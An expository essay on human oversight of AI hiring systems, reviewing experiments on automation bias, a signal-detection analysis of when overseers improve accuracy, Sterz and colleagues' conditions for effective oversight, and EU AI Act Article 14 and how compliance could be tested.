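A manager who searches the Bs and Cs for underrated applicants must decide for each one whether to go by the system's rating or her own impression. Reliance means letting the system's output determine the decision, and it is appropriate only when the output is right. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and either can occur without the other. For example, a manager may distrust the ratings but follow them because she has twenty minutes to fill the post.

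Agreement with the system does not prove reliance either. If she plays all six recordings, prefers the second applicant, and only then sees an A beside his name, she has agreed with the system without relying on it. If the A had been there from the start, her choice would look the same, and she might not know how much the letter had influenced her. It is easier to tell reliance from independent agreement when the system makes mistakes.

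### Hiring with a faulty ranking

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) planted mistakes in a simulated hiring dashboard. In a university computer room, 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, played human resources professionals. They filled two management posts, each time choosing and ranking five of ten applicants within ten minutes. The dashboard opened with a list of the applicants and their suitability ratings. Participants could click through to each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and then to the transcript of a conversation with a chatbot. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the profiles.

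Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, analysed how participants clicked through the dashboard. Their sample and design match those of Kupfer and colleagues, so the two papers count as one experiment. In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no profiles, and all 31 selections contained errors. This is a clear case of automation bias, which means following a system's output without checking it against other available information. In the remaining selections, participants who spread their attention evenly over the applicants chose better, partly because they also looked at more pages.

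In the first task, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant more than any other, and 20 did in the second. Malin and colleagues attribute this to the ranking and recommend showing applicants in random order. But every participant saw a ranked list, so they may have started at the top, as people do with any list.

The experiment also tested two kinds of reminder. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

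The warning about errors made people check more. In the first task they opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. Yet they did not choose significantly better. They averaged 4.39 correct picks out of five in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 and 4.46. They did rate their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. Kupfer and colleagues recommend such warnings to improve decisions, which goes beyond their results. However, the task left little room for improvement, since average scores were already above four.

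The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on correct picks, and Malin and colleagues found that it did not change the relationship between participants' search for information and the quality of their selections. But participants who received it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 compared with 2.64 in the control group). Perhaps they felt more responsible without acting on it. They may also have been repeating their instructions, because the statement they agreed with mentioned the data protection regulation, which only they had just read about.

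Professionals may behave differently from these students. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for the study, such as adding numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. Some decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI had produced the grades.

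Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, than automation bias.

The discriminatory AI still influenced participants. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared. An employer who looked only at the agreement rate would have concluded that the system had little effect.

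### Seeing a wrong rating before or after judging

When the system's rating is wrong, seeing it early can anchor the manager's judgement to the mistake. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest that overseers might judge a system's output better if they saw it only after making up their own minds.

The hiring experiments described so far cannot settle whether late support helps. The 2021 study varied the timing but used a perfect ranking, while the dashboard made errors but showed its ratings to everyone from the start. The medical findings are mixed. Physicians in Yin and colleagues' study recognised wrong advice better after judging first, but radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study mostly stuck to their first diagnosis. People who do that will resist correct ratings as well as wrong ones, so a study of late support has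 to distinguish better judgement of the system from a reluctance to change one's mind.

### Catching errors and raising false alarms

Signal detection theory offers a way to do this. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy, imperfect evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal is an error in the system's output. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she objects, given the evidence she has. For example, two managers with different response biases may both notice that a C-rated applicant sounds competent, but one will object to the rating at once while the other wants to hear more.

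Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no outputs on whether to invite an applicant, and 90 of them are right. The overseer reverses 6 of the 10 wrong outputs, but also 18 of the 90 right ones. That leaves 90 − 18 + 6 = 78 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 78% even though she caught most of the errors.

In general, if H is the share of wrong outputs she reverses and F the share of right outputs she reverses, she improves accuracy only when

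10 × H > 90 × F, or H > 9 × F.

Her H is 0.6 and her F is 0.2, a ratio of three to one. To break even while catching six errors, she could make at most six false objections. This becomes harder as the system improves, and if 99 in 100 outputs were right, the ratio would have to exceed 99 to one.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much it would help to tell the overseer to object less often. In its standard form, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and response bias is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For this overseer, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about 0.3. The positive c means that she already leans slightly against objecting.

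If her sensitivity stays the same, her best policy is to object only when she is extremely sure, about once in every hundred outputs. Accuracy would then rise to roughly 90.2%, a gain that barely justifies employing her. To reach 94% by catching six errors with only two false objections, she would need a d′ of about 2.3, twice her present sensitivity. She therefore needs better ways to tell which ratings are wrong, such as time with the recordings or knowledge of where the system usually fails.

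This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a company doesn't have to. If the system's ten errors were all discriminatory rejections, and the company considered each of them nine times as bad as a needless reversal, any overseer who did better than chance would be worth having. The comparison may also be unfair to her. If the company's alternative is a manager who works without the system and gets 70% right, 78% is an improvement.

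Accuracy and agreement rates alone do not reveal an overseer's response bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an option with "hypothesis-driven" AI, which offers evidence for and against the options and leaves the conclusion to the user. People using hypothesis-driven AI needed about as much evidence before deciding as people without AI. According to the paper, standard measures can miss such differences. Studies of early and late rankings should therefore report how often people reverse correct and incorrect outputs, as well as how often they agree.

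Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the account to unfair outputs, where it is harder to apply. Whether an overseer has correctly judged an output to be fair or unfair depends on the standard of fairness used, and someone has to choose that standard first.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues, including Langer, ask what has to be true of a person before her oversight can reduce risk. They name four conditions, all of which she must meet:

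- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the outcome. The manager has it if she can hire a C against the system's advice. She lacks it if her objections go to an inbox that nobody reads.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what to do about it. The manager needs the recordings, the job description and some idea of what the system measures. If it rates people with strong accents too low, she has to know that this can happen.
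- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. A manager who is listening to her eightieth recording of the day may no longer be able to pay attention, however good her intentions.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A manager who cares only about filling the post by Friday does not meet this condition, even if she meets the other three.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. A company therefore cannot fix poor oversight by declaring someone responsible. The participants who read that the law held them responsible learned nothing new about the dashboard's errors.

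The fourth condition is especially hard to meet in hiring. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair list only by inviting people who appear less suitable. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study faced a similar conflict. The discriminatory hiring AI was more accurate in the researchers' tests (91% compared with 85%), so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines.

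Accountability can also work against good oversight. A manager who expects to explain her decisions may look at the applicants more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may accept a wrong rating because she cannot put her doubts into words.

The four conditions come from conceptual work, and Sterz and colleagues say that much about applying them in practice still needs empirical research. They don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. The signal detection account can provide part of the answer. In the case above, the overseer has enough epistemic access to improve accuracy only if she can catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which she objects to correct outputs.

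### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages.

Under Article 14, the company that provides a hiring system must supply it in a form that enables overseers to:

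- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every hiring system needs all of them in full. Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm certain results separately, but only for systems that identify people, not for those that rate applicants.

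Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The power to override and stop the system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system corresponds to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, since the law regulates what people do. The list also omits understanding the system's input. A manager may correctly interpret a C as "low fit" without knowing that the applicant's recording broke off after ten seconds.

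### Whether a human presence protects applicants

In *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for a general audience, Langer, Baum and Laux call the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". They imagine two hospitals that use the same AI, "DocBot", to plan treatments. One uses the plans directly, while in the other doctors review them. If DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%, it is unclear how the doctors are supposed to know when to overrule it, yet most people would probably trust the second hospital more.

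They argue that there is stronger evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to accept AI than that it improves decisions. In two experiments, Kares, König and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, found that people trusted a preselection by a human and a system together about as much as one by a human alone, and more than one by a system alone. This trust is unwarranted if the human changes nothing. A rejected applicant may assume that the manager could explain the rating or would have corrected it, when she could do neither, and her presence may have made him less likely to complain.

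Langer, Baum and Laux object that Article 14 focuses on reducing risk, although the evidence that human oversight does this is weak, and neglects other things a human could contribute, such as explaining a decision or giving people someone to appeal to. They would keep oversight, but ask companies to decide first what purpose the human should serve, and then to design the system, the training and the working conditions around it.

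Their pessimism about error detection depends partly on what they compare. They report that people with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, but may do slightly better than people alone. In hiring, using the AI alone is often not a legal option, because the EU's data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may therefore be choosing between a manager with a system and a manager without one.

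People do catch errors in some settings. Both the In-Mind article and Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, as an example of operators who identified a system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also cite research in which practice with faulty outputs made people better at spotting them later. So the naivety lies mainly in expecting people to detect errors merely because a company has put them in charge.

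Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, respond by taking some of the burden off the individual. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar with researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It distinguishes oversight of single outputs as they appear, of the system's behaviour over time, and of its legal compliance. Someone who examines a system's ratings of six thousand applicants can notice that it rates women slightly lower than men, which a manager with six applicants cannot see, and may then have the developer retrain it.

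Adding people also creates problems. Working through a hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. For example, a manager who has relied on AI to choose applicants for five years may no longer notice a bad rating. Their framework organises these concerns, but they do not test whether its layers catch more errors.

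### How to test for compliance

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is demanding, and it is hard to establish whether a company meets it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor could work through a checklist that asks, for example, whether overseers have received training, whether they know about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct errors.

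Checklists take little effort to use, but oversight can pass one and still not work. In the dashboard experiment, participants who had read about possible errors would have passed a checklist item on awareness. They also checked more, but they did not choose significantly better applicants than the control group.

The company could run a direct test similar to that experiment by planting known errors among real ratings, then counting how many the manager catches and how many correct ratings she reverses. Kupfer and colleagues propose a similar method for training, in which the system makes deliberate errors and points out those that users miss.

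Such tests need more cases than one might expect. If a manager catches six of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that results from one workplace may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Small businesses may not be able to afford the testing. But without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact.

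Fairness is even harder to test, because the tester has to know which ratings are wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether an overseer in the hiring company would be bound by the software provider's interpretation of fairness. If the overseer interprets fairness differently, leaving a rating alone may count as automation bias under one interpretation and as sound judgement under the other. For now, they consider expert testimony the only viable way to prove automation bias.
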